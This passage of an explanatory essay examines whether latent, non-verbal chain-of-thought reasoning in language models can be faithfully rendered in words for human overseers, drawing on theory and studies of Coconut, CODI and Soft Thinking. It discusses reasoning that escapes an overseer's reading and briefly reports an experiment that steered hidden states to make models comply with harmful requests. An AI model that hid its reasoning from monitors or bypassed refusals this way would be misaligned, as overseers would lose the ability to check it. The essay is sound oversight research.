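For example, suppose a graph has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 3→5, 5→6 and 7→8. The start is node 1, and the candidates are nodes 6 and 8.

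| Steps taken | Nodes in the latent thought | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.408 |

The model uses both of its layers to get from the second row of the table to the third. The first layer has already copied the two ends of each edge onto a marker that follows the edge in the prompt, so the model can look up an edge by its starting node. The second layer compares the current thought with all of these starting nodes. Five edges match because they start at 1, 2 or 3, and the layer adds their end nodes to the thought. If it divides its attention equally among them, each edge contributes 0.2 (ignoring some scaling between the layers). Nodes 2, 3 and 5 each gain 0.2, and node 4 gains 0.4 because two of the edges lead to it.

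The weights are now uneven, and in practice some nodes that don't belong would also have small weights. A small network at the end of the layer removes everything below a threshold and sets the remaining weights equal. After rescaling, the thought contains nodes 1 to 5, each with a weight of 0.447.

One more step adds node 6 to the thought, with a weight of 0.408. When the model reaches the answer marker, it compares the two candidates, nodes 6 and 8, with this latest thought. It answers 6 because node 8 is absent from the thought.

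The number of thoughts needed depends on the graph's diameter, the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, about ten thoughts are enough. The best result Zhu and colleagues could cite for a model with a fixed number of layers that reasons in text needs $O(n^2)$ steps, where $n$ is the number of nodes, or on the order of 10,000 steps for 100 nodes. They left open whether fewer written steps would be enough, so their theorem doesn't prove that text must be slower. Their construction also needs a vector at least as long as the vocabulary, because it gives every word a direction at right angles to all the others.

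This case is easy to translate. "Nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, equally weighted" exactly describes the thought after two steps. Anyone with the table of embeddings can recover the original thought by adding the five vectors and rescaling the sum. Without the table, a reader still learns which nodes the search has reached. The whole chain of thoughts can be written as "1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 6". So a list can express, without loss, the leading theoretical example of a thought that holds many possibilities at once. Whether trained models organise their thoughts this neatly is an empirical question.

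The more likely mistake here is to put more into words than the thought contains. Zhu and colleagues' formula for a thought contains only nodes, although they describe each thought as a superposition of search traces, which suggests routes. After two steps, the thought doesn't show whether the search reached node 4 through node 2 or through node 3. Rendering it as "the model is comparing the route through 2 with the route through 3" would therefore be a confabulation, though a plausible one.

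### When the list outgrows the reader

A list is readable only if it is short. Suppose a search starts from one node and every node leads to three new ones. A thought of the kind Zhu and colleagues constructed contains every node reached so far, which is 121 nodes after four steps and 88,573 after ten. Someone who read 250 names a minute would finish the shorter list in half a minute and the longer one in almost six hours. The longer list is just as accurate, but a person with only ten minutes could not get the whole thought from it.

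Growth of this kind strains the vector as well. With one direction for each node, 88,573 nodes need a vector of at least 88,573 numbers. A model can pack more nodes into fewer numbers if it lets their directions overlap slightly, but only up to a point. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, give a bound for the worst case. If someone is to recover reliably which $B$ of $v$ possible states a vector contains, its length has to be at least of the order of

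$$B\log\frac{v}{B}$$

The bound leaves a constant factor unspecified. If that factor is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold about 540 states out of 100,000. The true figure could be several times larger or smaller, but this estimate suggests that a list of the states would fill a page or two.

Gozeten and colleagues saw a limit of this kind in small models. In their task, a model receives a few numbers and puts a plus or a minus in front of each to make the total as small as possible without falling below zero. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. They trained the model to follow many choices of sign at once. Its first latent thought should be an even blend of 2 and −2, and its second an even blend of the four possible totals after the first two numbers, −3, −1, 1 and 3.

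Four input numbers allow 16 combinations of signs, and Gozeten and colleagues trained models to follow 1, 4, 8 or all 16 of them. With vectors of only 16 numbers, the models that followed 8 combinations got 67% of the puzzles right, and those that followed all 16 got 55%. With vectors of 24 numbers, which had room for the extra alternatives, the models that followed all 16 did best, at 97%.

Storage sets a further limit, however the set is packed. Picking out an arbitrary set of 59,049 nodes from 100,000 takes about 97,600 bits, and the 4,096-number vector has only 65,536. It could represent a set of that size only if the set followed some rule that let it be stored in fewer bits. But a sentence can often state such a rule. "Every node within ten steps of the start" is eight words long and stays true however large the set becomes. It also shows what the nodes have in common, which the full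 list doesn't. To check whether a particular node belongs, a reader can search the graph or have a computer search the list.

A set of alternatives is still hard to translate when it fits in the vector but follows no rule that a person would recognise. If the set has 500 members, the translator must either list them all or write a summary that leaves some out. A patient reader can get everything from the full list, but a hurried reader who relies on the summary may miss something important. An overseer worried about one dangerous option among the 500 would rather have the full list and a search tool.

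### When is a weight a degree of confidence?

All the nodes in Zhu and colleagues' construction have equal weight. If a model weights its alternatives unequally, a text can state the weights to any precision in numerals. Five significant digits are enough to identify any number stored at 16 bits, so a translator doesn't have to use vaguer words such as "probably". It is harder to establish what a weight means than to state its value.

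In the small graph, nodes 1, 2 and 3 each have a weight of 0.577 after one step. This number comes from the rescaling and depends only on how many nodes are in the set. It would be wrong to put it into words as "the model is 58% confident in each of nodes 1, 2 and 3", both because all three are certainly reachable and because the percentages add up to 173%.

When the model follows every combination of signs in Gozeten and colleagues' task, the target weight for each total is instead the share of combinations that lead to it. If the input begins with 2 and 2, two of the four combinations lead to a total of 0, one leads to 4 and one to −4, so the target weights are 0.5 for 0 and 0.25 for each of the others. These weights don't measure how likely each total is to lead to the right answer.

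A weight is a credence, meaning a degree of confidence, only if later computation uses it as one. Gozeten and colleagues state a condition under which this happens. Suppose that a latent thought $z$ blends the embeddings $e_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. The condition is that

$$p(\text{next}\mid z)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,p(\text{next}\mid e_j)$$

The condition is that the model's response to the blend must be the weighted average of its responses to each hypothesis. Suppose a thought gives one hypothesis a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. If the condition holds, it answers "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A model that acted only on its leading hypothesis would answer "yes" with probability 0.9. The vector could be identical in both models, but "70% confident" would be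 a fair description of the first and a misleading one of the second. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the weights and see how the answers change.

Gozeten and colleagues also assume that each step depends only on the question and the latest thought. With it, they prove that one run with latent thoughts gives the same final probabilities as the average of many ordinary runs, in which the model picks a single word at each step. In plain English, a weight of 0.7 on a state then means that if the model wrote out its reasoning 100 times, about 70 attempts would pass through that state.

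The paper also examines a compromise in which the model samples $K$ words at each step and feeds in their average. One such run estimates the final probabilities about as well as $K$ separate runs in text. For models that meet these conditions, enough written attempts together approximate what the continuous version computes in a single run.

Many networks won't meet these conditions. Gozeten and colleagues show that the conditions hold for a network they designed for the plus-and-minus task, but the network Zhu and colleagues designed fails the averaging condition. Its last operation sets every weight above the threshold to the same value, so the extra contribution node 4 received from its second edge disappears before the next step. Trained transformers contain many operations that don't preserve averages, so a translator shouldn't assume that a number between 0 and 1 is a probability.

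Even a genuine probability may partly reflect a choice between words rather than between the things they describe. Suppose that a model using Soft Thinking, which blends word embeddings by their probabilities, is about to state where a missing ring is. It gives "sofa" 0.35, "couch" 0.35 and "bed" 0.3. If we read these as three alternatives, the model seems to have almost no preference. But a sofa is a couch, so the model is 70% confident that the ring is there, and roughly half of its apparent indecision is about which word to use.

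Conversely, a model may put all its weight on "bank" as the next word while splitting that weight between a river bank and a place that lends money. The translator then has to group the weights by meaning, which requires knowing which differences matter to the model's later steps. This problem doesn't arise in the two theoretical papers because, unlike in ordinary language, each word has only one meaning. Zhu and colleagues give every node its own word, and Gozeten and colleagues do the same for every possible total.

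Describing a model's uncertainty can take many more numbers when the alternatives depend on each other. Suppose a model is uncertain about the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. If the answers are independent, ten probabilities express its whole view. If any answer may depend on any of the others, a full account needs the probability of every combination. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, and since their probabilities add up to 1, the last one can be calculated from the other 1,023. A table of 1,023 numbers still counts as text, but few people could reason with it.

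The vector has the same problem. If each probability takes one number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has room for twelve yes-or-no matters, which need 4,095, but not for thirteen, which need 8,191. A model that tracks many related matters therefore has to rely on a simpler structure, and English can often express that structure. For example, if ten flights leave in sequence and each delay depends only on whether the previous flight was late, 19 figures are enough: one for the first flight and two for each of the other nine. A sentence can explain this pattern, with the figures in a short table.

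A simple weighted sum of words can even lose a dependency that an ordinary sentence keeps. Suppose that a detective puzzle leaves two possibilities, that Anna used the knife or that Boris used the rope. Write $a$, $b$, $k$ and $r$ for the embeddings of Anna, Boris, knife and rope. Then

$$\tfrac12(a+k)+\tfrac12(b+r)=\tfrac12(a+r)+\tfrac12(b+k)$$

The vector for "Anna with the knife or Boris with the rope" is the same as the vector for "Anna with the rope or Boris with the knife". To distinguish the two, a model has to store the pairs in some other way, for instance by giving each pair its own direction. In the sentence, "with" links each person to a weapon and "or" separates the pairs.

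### Describing an uncommitted state and being in one

A defender of untranslatability can accept all of this and still object that lists leave out something essential. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning in chess, explains the idea behind this objection. A latent thought is never reduced to one entry in the vocabulary, so it can in principle represent several continuations at once. Written reasoning has to choose one step, which may only turn out to be wrong afterwards. One could go further and argue that every sentence about a latent thought is a commitment too. "Knight 0.6, bishop 0.4" is a definite statement about a vector that was not definite about anything, so the translation would destroy the property that made the thought useful.

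A sentence can be definite even when the state it describes is unsettled. "The coin is still in the air" is a definite sentence about a coin that hasn't landed. In the same way, "the model leans towards moving the knight but has not ruled out the bishop" is a definite claim about a model that hasn't settled on a move. The words in a chain of thought are different, because the model reads them back in and reasons from them, so writing "move the knight" affects everything that comes next. A rendering is a report for an overseer, and the model doesn't have to read it.

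A blend can also represent several facts at once, rather than indecision between alternatives. After one step in the small graph, the thought contains nodes 1, 2 and 3 because the start connects to all of them. A sentence can say without hedging that all three nodes are reachable.

Writing "nodes 1, 2 and 3" on paper describes the latent thought but does not advance the search, whereas feeding the thought itself back into the network brings in every neighbouring node at once. The difference in computing power can be large. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with latent thoughts that solved nearly all of their test puzzles, while a twelve-layer model that reasoned in text solved 83%. Guessing would have solved half.

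But the extra power isn't evidence that latent thoughts hold content words can't express. In the graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, the model needs about ten latent thoughts, while the best method known for text needs on the order of 10,000 steps. A list of at most 100 node names, each with the step at which it first appears, would record everything in those ten thoughts, because a node stays in every later thought once the search has reached it. Reasoning in text takes many steps to find the nodes, but stating them after the latent reasoner has found them takes few words.

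*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also describes the difference as one of computation. It proves that latent thoughts allow efficient parallel computation, while a written chain of thought allows approximate counting by random sampling. So picking one word at random is sometimes useful, even though it seems to be only a loss in the capacity argument.

Text can even carry alternatives while the reasoning is still going on. *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes a language model that pauses its main chain of reasoning at a difficult point and writes several independent lines of thought at once. It then writes a summary comparing their results and continues from there. Each line follows one approach, but the model as a whole has not yet chosen between them, and an overseer can read them all. The drawback is the extra text, which grows with the number of lines.

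A description of a latent thought may not work as a substitute for it, which limits what a rendering can be used for. An overseer who wants to know what a model is considering needs only the description. But a developer might hope to make a latent reasoner safe by replacing each latent thought with its rendering and having the model continue from the words. The model might then slow down or fail, even if every rendering were accurate and complete.

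The objection is stronger when the alternatives in a vector don't remain separate. Suppose that half of a thought stands for "steer left" and half for "steer right", and that the later layers average the two, so the car goes straight on. "Left 0.5, right 0.5" gives the correct alternatives and weights, but a reader would expect a turn. Gozeten and colleagues' averaging condition rules this case out, because under it the car would go left half the time and right half the time. Where the condition fails, a translator has to find out what the blend does and name that. English has the phrase "straight on" for the car, but a blend of less familiar alternatives might affect the model's reasoning in a way that no existing word or phrase describes.

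## What have researchers found when they decoded real latent thoughts?

A latent thought can in theory hold many alternatives at once, but training may not produce such thoughts. To find out what the latent thoughts of trained models contain, researchers have projected them onto the vocabulary, removed them, swapped them between problems and altered them slightly. Most of these experiments use Coconut or CODI models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are logic puzzles or school arithmetic.

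### The original evidence for parallel search

A ProsQA puzzle gives a list of invented facts, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and asks which of two categories a person belongs to. Hao and colleagues looked for signs of search by stopping Coconut's latent phase early and making the model write out the remaining steps. In one puzzle, Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one latent thought, the model's most likely next category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. The facts link Alex to "rorpus" through "grimpus", another of the four, and not through "lempus", so the model had not committed to the category it ranked highest after one thought.

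Across the whole test set, the second and third candidates also had a considerable share of the probability after the first thought. After the second thought, the top candidate was further ahead. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model performs something like a breadth-first search, which follows every branch one step at a time, and narrows the search as it goes.

This evidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A model that reasons in text also divides its probability among several next words, so this spread doesn't show that a latent thought represents several possible routes at once. Hao and colleagues also found that the probabilities separated right from wrong categories better near the ends of the graph than near the start. A model that had already found the destination might produce the same pattern if it was better at naming categories close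 to it.

The Coconut researchers' own comparison models gave another reason for doubt. They trained one model through the same stages as Coconut, deleting the written steps without replacing them with latent thoughts. It solved 95.5% of the puzzles, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. A model with a fixed filler token in place of each thought solved 96.6%, while one that reasoned in text solved only 77.5%. Nearly all of Coconut's advantage over text on these puzzles therefore came from the training schedule. Latent thoughts made more difference in arithmetic, where Coconut solved 34.1% of problems, compared with 21.6% for the model without thoughts and 24.1% for the one with fillers.

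### Removing the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and three newer small models on ProsQA. They removed all the latent thoughts at test time and checked which of the two answers each model assigned the higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without its latent thoughts. The largest drop was 1.0 percentage point, in a model with 135 million parameters.

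They also projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary and compared the probabilities of different categories in each puzzle. In a model trained to reason in text, the correct next category was the most probable in the early steps, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer was the most probable from the first step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that the model works out the answer in a single pass as it reads the puzzle, then copies it from thought to thought.

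In a second study, cutting the reasoning short led to the same result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, measured how many of a model's six latent thoughts it needed before its answer stopped changing. They tested Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. On ProsQA, these models needed 0% to 4% of their thoughts on average, whereas models that reasoned in text needed 75% to 98% of their written steps. In arithmetic, the Coconut and CODI models needed 22.5% to 69% of their thoughts.

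Latent reasoners might do well on ProsQA only because their training includes written solutions, which a model trained to answer directly never sees. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. The Coconut versions had the same ProsQA accuracy whether they answered directly or after latent thoughts, and the CODI versions' accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points.

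So these models don't need latent thoughts to solve the puzzles, although they may still perform some kind of search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a model could search while it processes the prompt, or with its latent thoughts when they aren't cut short.

If the model does solve the puzzle while reading it, "the answer is zhorpus" could be a faithful translation of every latent thought, but an overseer would learn nothing from it about how the model reached that answer. The steps would be in the ordinary hidden states that the model computed over the question, so the overseer would have to translate those instead.

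### Blends that behave like single words

Soft Thinking seems to guarantee superposed alternatives, because it feeds the model a weighted blend of word embeddings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested it on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, while it solved mathematics problems. At every fiftieth step they ran the model twice from the same point, once with the blend and once with only the word that had the most weight. The resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same direction.)

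One reason for the similarity is that most blends contained little besides their main word. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, averaged 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of two words weighted 96% and 4%. When the weight was spread more evenly, it was usually between punctuation marks or prepositions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues remark that a mixture of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about syntax and doesn't explore two lines of reasoning.

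They also gave Pythia-1B, another small language model, equal mixtures of randomly chosen words and projected its hidden states onto the vocabulary layer by layer. The projections were spread over many words until the last layers, where they narrowed sharply. In a copy with random, untrained weights, they stayed spread out. In versions of Pythia saved at successive points in its training, the narrowing became gradually stronger as training went on. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute this to training the model to predict one word at a time, which teaches it to narrow its prediction to one word at the end.

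This is a plausible account of the last layers, but the model could predict the next word confidently while its middle layers still represent the blended words separately. Models also gain little from keeping random words separate. The direct comparison in QwQ-32B is stronger evidence, and it applies to the blends that Soft Thinking actually produces.

### Small models that keep their alternatives

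Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find superposed alternatives in small transformers that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. During training, each model had to name the first node on the route after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on. When the researchers projected the thoughts, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. The pattern persisted when they first trained a model on written solutions.

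These models also depended on their thoughts. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Guessing between the two candidates would score 50%, so without its thoughts the model was probably naming some other node. In training, the number of thoughts had indicated how far along the route to look, so removing them may also have removed that cue. The drop was smaller in three further runs with a model of the same size, which averaged 96.0% with latent thoughts and 30.9% without.

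Wider vectors helped much more than extra layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, the best had two layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A twelve-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers solved only 72.4% of the problems with its thoughts and 70.0% without them. With vectors of 64 numbers or fewer, no model solved more than 68.3%, and the thoughts added at most about 3 percentage points. Gozeten and colleagues also found that narrow vectors had too little room for all the alternatives.

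These thoughts would be easy to put into words. "Most likely wug, possibly zug", with the probabilities attached, would state what the projection shows. But such thoughts have so far been found only in tiny models with a made-up vocabulary, while fine-tuned language models learned to solve the same kind of puzzle without them.

| Study | Model | Task | What replaces latent reasoning | With thoughts | Without |
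|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Coconut on GPT-2 | ProsQA | A separate model trained without thoughts | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Hao and colleagues | Coconut on GPT-2 | Arithmetic | A separate model trained without thoughts | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Coconut on GPT-2 | ProsQA | The same model, thoughts removed | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two layers, from scratch | Simplified ProsQA | The same model, thoughts removed | 94.5% | 13.8% |
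| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut on GPT-2 | Arithmetic | The same model's direct answers | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | CODI on GPT-2 | Arithmetic | The same model's direct answers | 33.7% | 27.8% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | CODI on Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | The same model's direct answers | 33.7% | 36.1% |

The arithmetic results are mixed because the comparisons measure different things. A model trained only to answer after latent thoughts often changes its answer when it gets fewer of them. If it has also been trained to answer directly, it can often do as well without them. It may still use latent thoughts when it has them, so their content is still worth studying.

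### Searching for a known solution

Arithmetic is a convenient test because researchers know the correct steps and can look for the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten words each latent thought pointed to most strongly and searched them for a complete solution.

Their first procedure starts from the answer and works backwards. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Starting from 70, the search looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and finds 30 in the second vector of the latent phase and 40 in the fifth. It must then find 10 and 3 before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40. All four numbers are there, so the search counts the solution as found.

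Coconut on GPT-2 gave the best results. Among the problems it answered correctly, the search found the standard solution in 54% and at least one known valid solution in 65%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe also let the search take starting numbers from the question, even if those numbers didn't appear in a latent thought, that figure rose to 93%.

The other three models, Coconut on Llama and both versions of CODI, scored between 65% and 71% with this help but 8% to 17% without it. Their thoughts usually held intermediate results but not the numbers used to calculate them. This isn't necessarily a fault in the rendering, since the question is still available to the model and the overseer. But on a correctly answered two-step problem, a search that can take numbers from the question needs to find only one intermediate result.

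The top ten words at several positions might contain a matching set of numbers by accident. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, which is good evidence that the projections don't match just any solution. But the test is lenient in one respect. The search can use numbers from the question without finding them among the top words, which helps it find the correct solution more than solutions from other problems, since those mostly use different numbers. Wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers would have been a stricter test.

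The search did worse on longer solutions. It succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems and 38% of five-step ones for Coconut on GPT-2, and the rate fell from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2. Some of these failures came from the search method. In a problem about crabs, the known solution added two numbers, stored the sum and then added a third. The model appeared to add all three at once, which was valid but not on the list of known solutions. In another problem, the model seemed to represent 30% as "30", while the search was looking for 30 divided by 100.

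### Finding a solution nobody supplied

An overseer usually won't have a correct solution, and a model that makes a mistake may not be following one. For such cases, Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second procedure that works forwards, without a known solution. It assumes that the highest-ranked number in a latent thought's projection is the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that could produce that number from figures in the question, earlier results and other numbers in the projections. It tests these candidates by changing a number in the question, running the model again and checking whether the result changes as it should under the proposed calculation.

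They illustrate the procedure with CODI on Llama. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The third vector pointed to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 23 turned the 17 into 18, as both sums predict. Changing 5 to 6 turned it into 16, which fits only the first sum, since the second predicts 18. Changing 10 to 20 left it at 17, whereas the second sum predicts 7. The first sum passed all three checks and the second passed one. (The third check had to alter the 22 or the 5 again to test the first sum, because 10 does not appear in it.)

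The procedure then found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completed the solution. The last step passed two of its three checks, so the solution would fail if every check had to pass.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this method to 460 problems whose numbers were distinct and each fit in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a solution for 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The strictest figure deserves the most weight, because in the medals example the wrong reading, 5 + 22 − 10, still passed one check. But the strictest test also rejects some correct readings, because the model may change its method or miscalculate when the question changes.

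Verified solutions were much rarer when the model's answer was wrong. The largest gap within a single model was 62 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model that skips steps is more likely to miscalculate. A missing solution is therefore often a sign that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show an overseer what the model did instead.

Moving to a larger model had no consistent effect. CODI's results changed by at most 8 points between GPT-2 and Llama, while Coconut's fell by up to 49 points. Two base models are too few to show whether size or some other difference caused that drop.

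### Does the model use what the reader sees?

A number may appear in a projection, and change when the question changes, without affecting the answer. Showing that it affects the answer requires altering the latent thought itself. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe such an experiment, which Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. Cywiński's team found that in CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, the third and fifth latent thoughts held the first two intermediate results of three-step problems. They then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, and confirmed that the model needed those results to perform well.

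In the medals problem, 17 and 39 also appeared at the third and fifth positions. The two studies therefore complement each other, because the prompt changes identify the calculation that leads to each number and the patching shows that the model relies on numbers stored at those positions. "22 − 5 = 17" comes close to a fully faithful rendering, one that correctly describes both the state and its role. Cywiński and colleagues found that, in a model trained to answer in all three ways, latent thoughts added 4.88 points to arithmetic accuracy over direct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points in their version of that experiment, so the benefit to accuracy is less certain than the content of the thoughts.

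Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, were far more negative about Coconut. They trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use latent thoughts and gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They swapped the reasoning between questions, so that a model might answer a question about law after reasoning about chemistry. When the models reasoned in text, accuracy fell by between 19 and 50 points. When the models used latent thoughts, accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points, and in two models it rose slightly.

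Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they made small, targeted changes to the vectors. They pushed hidden states away from the direction that marked a request as harmful, to try to make the model comply. In the two Llama models, this worked at least half the time during written reasoning and at most 5% of the time during latent reasoning. In the other two models, it worked at most 12% of the time during either kind of reasoning. The researchers call the latent thoughts placeholders and attribute the reasoning to the rest of the model.

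That fairly describes what these thoughts did on MMLU, but the models had learned to produce them on PrOntoQA, another set of puzzles about invented categories. That training didn't teach the models to encode facts about law or chemistry in latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that latent reasoners can solve PrOntoQA without their thoughts. The swap therefore shows that a model may produce latent thoughts and ignore them, which is a good reason to test whether a model uses its thoughts before translating them. It provides little evidence about thoughts that a model has learned to rely on.

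Zhang and colleagues also trained Coconut on data with misleading patterns, such as a version of MMLU in which 75% of the correct answers were option C. The model came to favour C even when C was wrong. They blame latent reasoning for encouraging such shortcuts, but they didn't train a text-reasoning model on the same data, so the biased data alone may explain the result.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, take the opposite view and call latent thoughts "compressed, faithful representations" of reasoning steps. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, a simple linear map brought a latent thought close to the hidden state at the end of the matching written step, raising the cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unmapped vectors. The word that the latent thought most strongly indicated matched the written step 38% of the time.

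These measurements show that the two kinds of state are related, but not that the latent thought contains the step. Both states come from the same question and may resemble each other for that reason. A useful control would have been to match each latent thought with a different step of the same solution, or with a similar problem.

The interventions by Chang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion. Removing every latent thought changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Transplanting a sequence of latent thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. Chang and colleagues emphasise that latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer more often (48.3%) than written ones did (30.0%). But the average shift in probability was tiny, and a model that had adopted another problem's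 plan should usually give a different answer.

Deliberate edits had a larger effect. Small adjustments to an early latent thought, calculated to favour the correct answer, changed up to 24.1% of answers, so the later computation does respond to the vectors. But an effective edit doesn't reveal what the original vector represented, because an edit calculated to change the answer can add information that wasn't there.

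### What the projections miss

A vocabulary projection gives a top ten list of words for any vector, even a meaningless one, which is why the search for solutions from other problems was necessary.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain that the method reveals only concepts that fit in a single token, and that it misses directions in the vector that don't line up with the vocabulary. Content that slightly shifts the probabilities of thousands of words, without favouring any of them, won't appear in the top ten. For three of their four models, the top ten words held at least 90% of the probability on a typical arithmetic problem. For CODI on Llama, it took about 5,000 words to reach the same share, so the top ten show much less of what that model's thoughts point to.

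The same limit affects the evidence about superposed alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition in terms of tokens, as a distribution over possible continuations, and look for it with the vocabulary projection. Their results are good evidence that single thoughts don't contain several competing words or categories. A model could still represent two alternative strategies that can't be named in a single word, and this method would not detect them.

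Numbers are unusually easy to read because many fit in one token, but they can still be misleading. The search can't look for a whole decimal, so it treats "5" as a possible sign of 0.5. In one recycling problem, the expected result was 21, but the projection showed 2100 and 210. The model may have stored 21 in a form that the projection garbled, or it may have combined two steps and never stored 21.

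A more serious gap is that operators such as plus and minus rarely appeared in the projections, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe left them out of the backward search. In one problem, Bailey starts with an unknown sum, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100. The right calculation is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answered 140. The projections contained 40, 100, 140 and, more weakly, 60, so the search found the correct solution even though the model seemed to have added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. Someone who put these thoughts into words as "100 − 40" would have supplied the minus sign from their own knowledge of the problem.

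The forward procedure partly fills this gap, because addition and subtraction would give different results when a number in the question changes. But it tests how the result depends on the question, and the latent thought may not need to contain a "minus" for that relation to hold. The layers that compute the next thought could do the subtraction instead. The sentence "the model subtracts 40 from 100" would then describe the computation, and a translator could not confirm it from the vector alone.

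Training also tied all of these readable thoughts to words, either to written solutions (in Coconut and CODI) or to the names of nodes (in the small models trained from scratch). Hao and colleagues tried training Coconut without the stages, so it had to learn its latent thoughts from questions and answers alone. It scored 14.4% in arithmetic and 76.1% on ProsQA, no better than a model that answered directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during its initial training, with less help from written solutions.

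Research suggests that the regular pattern in short arithmetic problems doesn't always hold on other tasks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Jia Liang and Liangming Pan (2026) studied CODI on chains of calculations with only one valid route, and found the intermediate results in its latent thoughts when there were fewer than three steps. In longer chains, the middle results were missing, and the model computed the last step only when it produced its answer.

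Recurrent-depth models have so far been harder to decode. Jonas Geiping and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their model, Huginn, and saw distinct geometric patterns as it repeated its middle layers, but these patterns don't show what the states represent. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) applied versions of vocabulary projection to the same model. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Lu's team found evidence against both a gradual refinement of the answer and a sequence of steps like those in a chain of thought. The projections also became less meaningful as the number of loops grew. The reasoning may have no such steps, or the intermediate states may just not share a format with the vocabulary, and projection can't distinguish between these explanations.

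### Thoughts built from words

Designers can avoid part of the problem by allowing only latent thoughts that have a verbal description from the start. Soft Thinking does this with its blends. Jingcheng Deng and colleagues have proposed training a model to reason with superpositions in the space of its vocabulary, but Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test this method.

It may also be possible to bring existing latent thoughts closer to words without losing accuracy. Chang and colleagues moved hidden states in Coconut and CODI slightly towards the kind of blend that Soft Thinking uses, and accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The gain is small, and moving a thought part of the way doesn't make the printed words a full account of it.

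Another option would be to restrict each thought to one entry in a fixed list of codes. An overseer could then record the thought in full by noting its code. An ordinary chain of thought already works like this, with words as the codes. If the model learns the codes during training instead, a label like "code 317" identifies a thought without explaining it. Someone then has to work out what each code means by observing when the model uses it and what happens when they swap it for another. One code might also mean different things in different contexts.

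Even a perfect record of such thoughts would describe only what passes from one step to the next. It would leave out how the layers process a blend or a code, and the hidden states from earlier positions that the model can attend to.

Restricting the thoughts to words may also limit the model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of continuous thoughts may be the flexibility to express intermediate computations that correspond to no word. If they are right, keeping every thought close to the vocabulary would make the thoughts easier to read partly by preventing the model from having the ones that are hardest to translate.

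## Are there contents that no words name?

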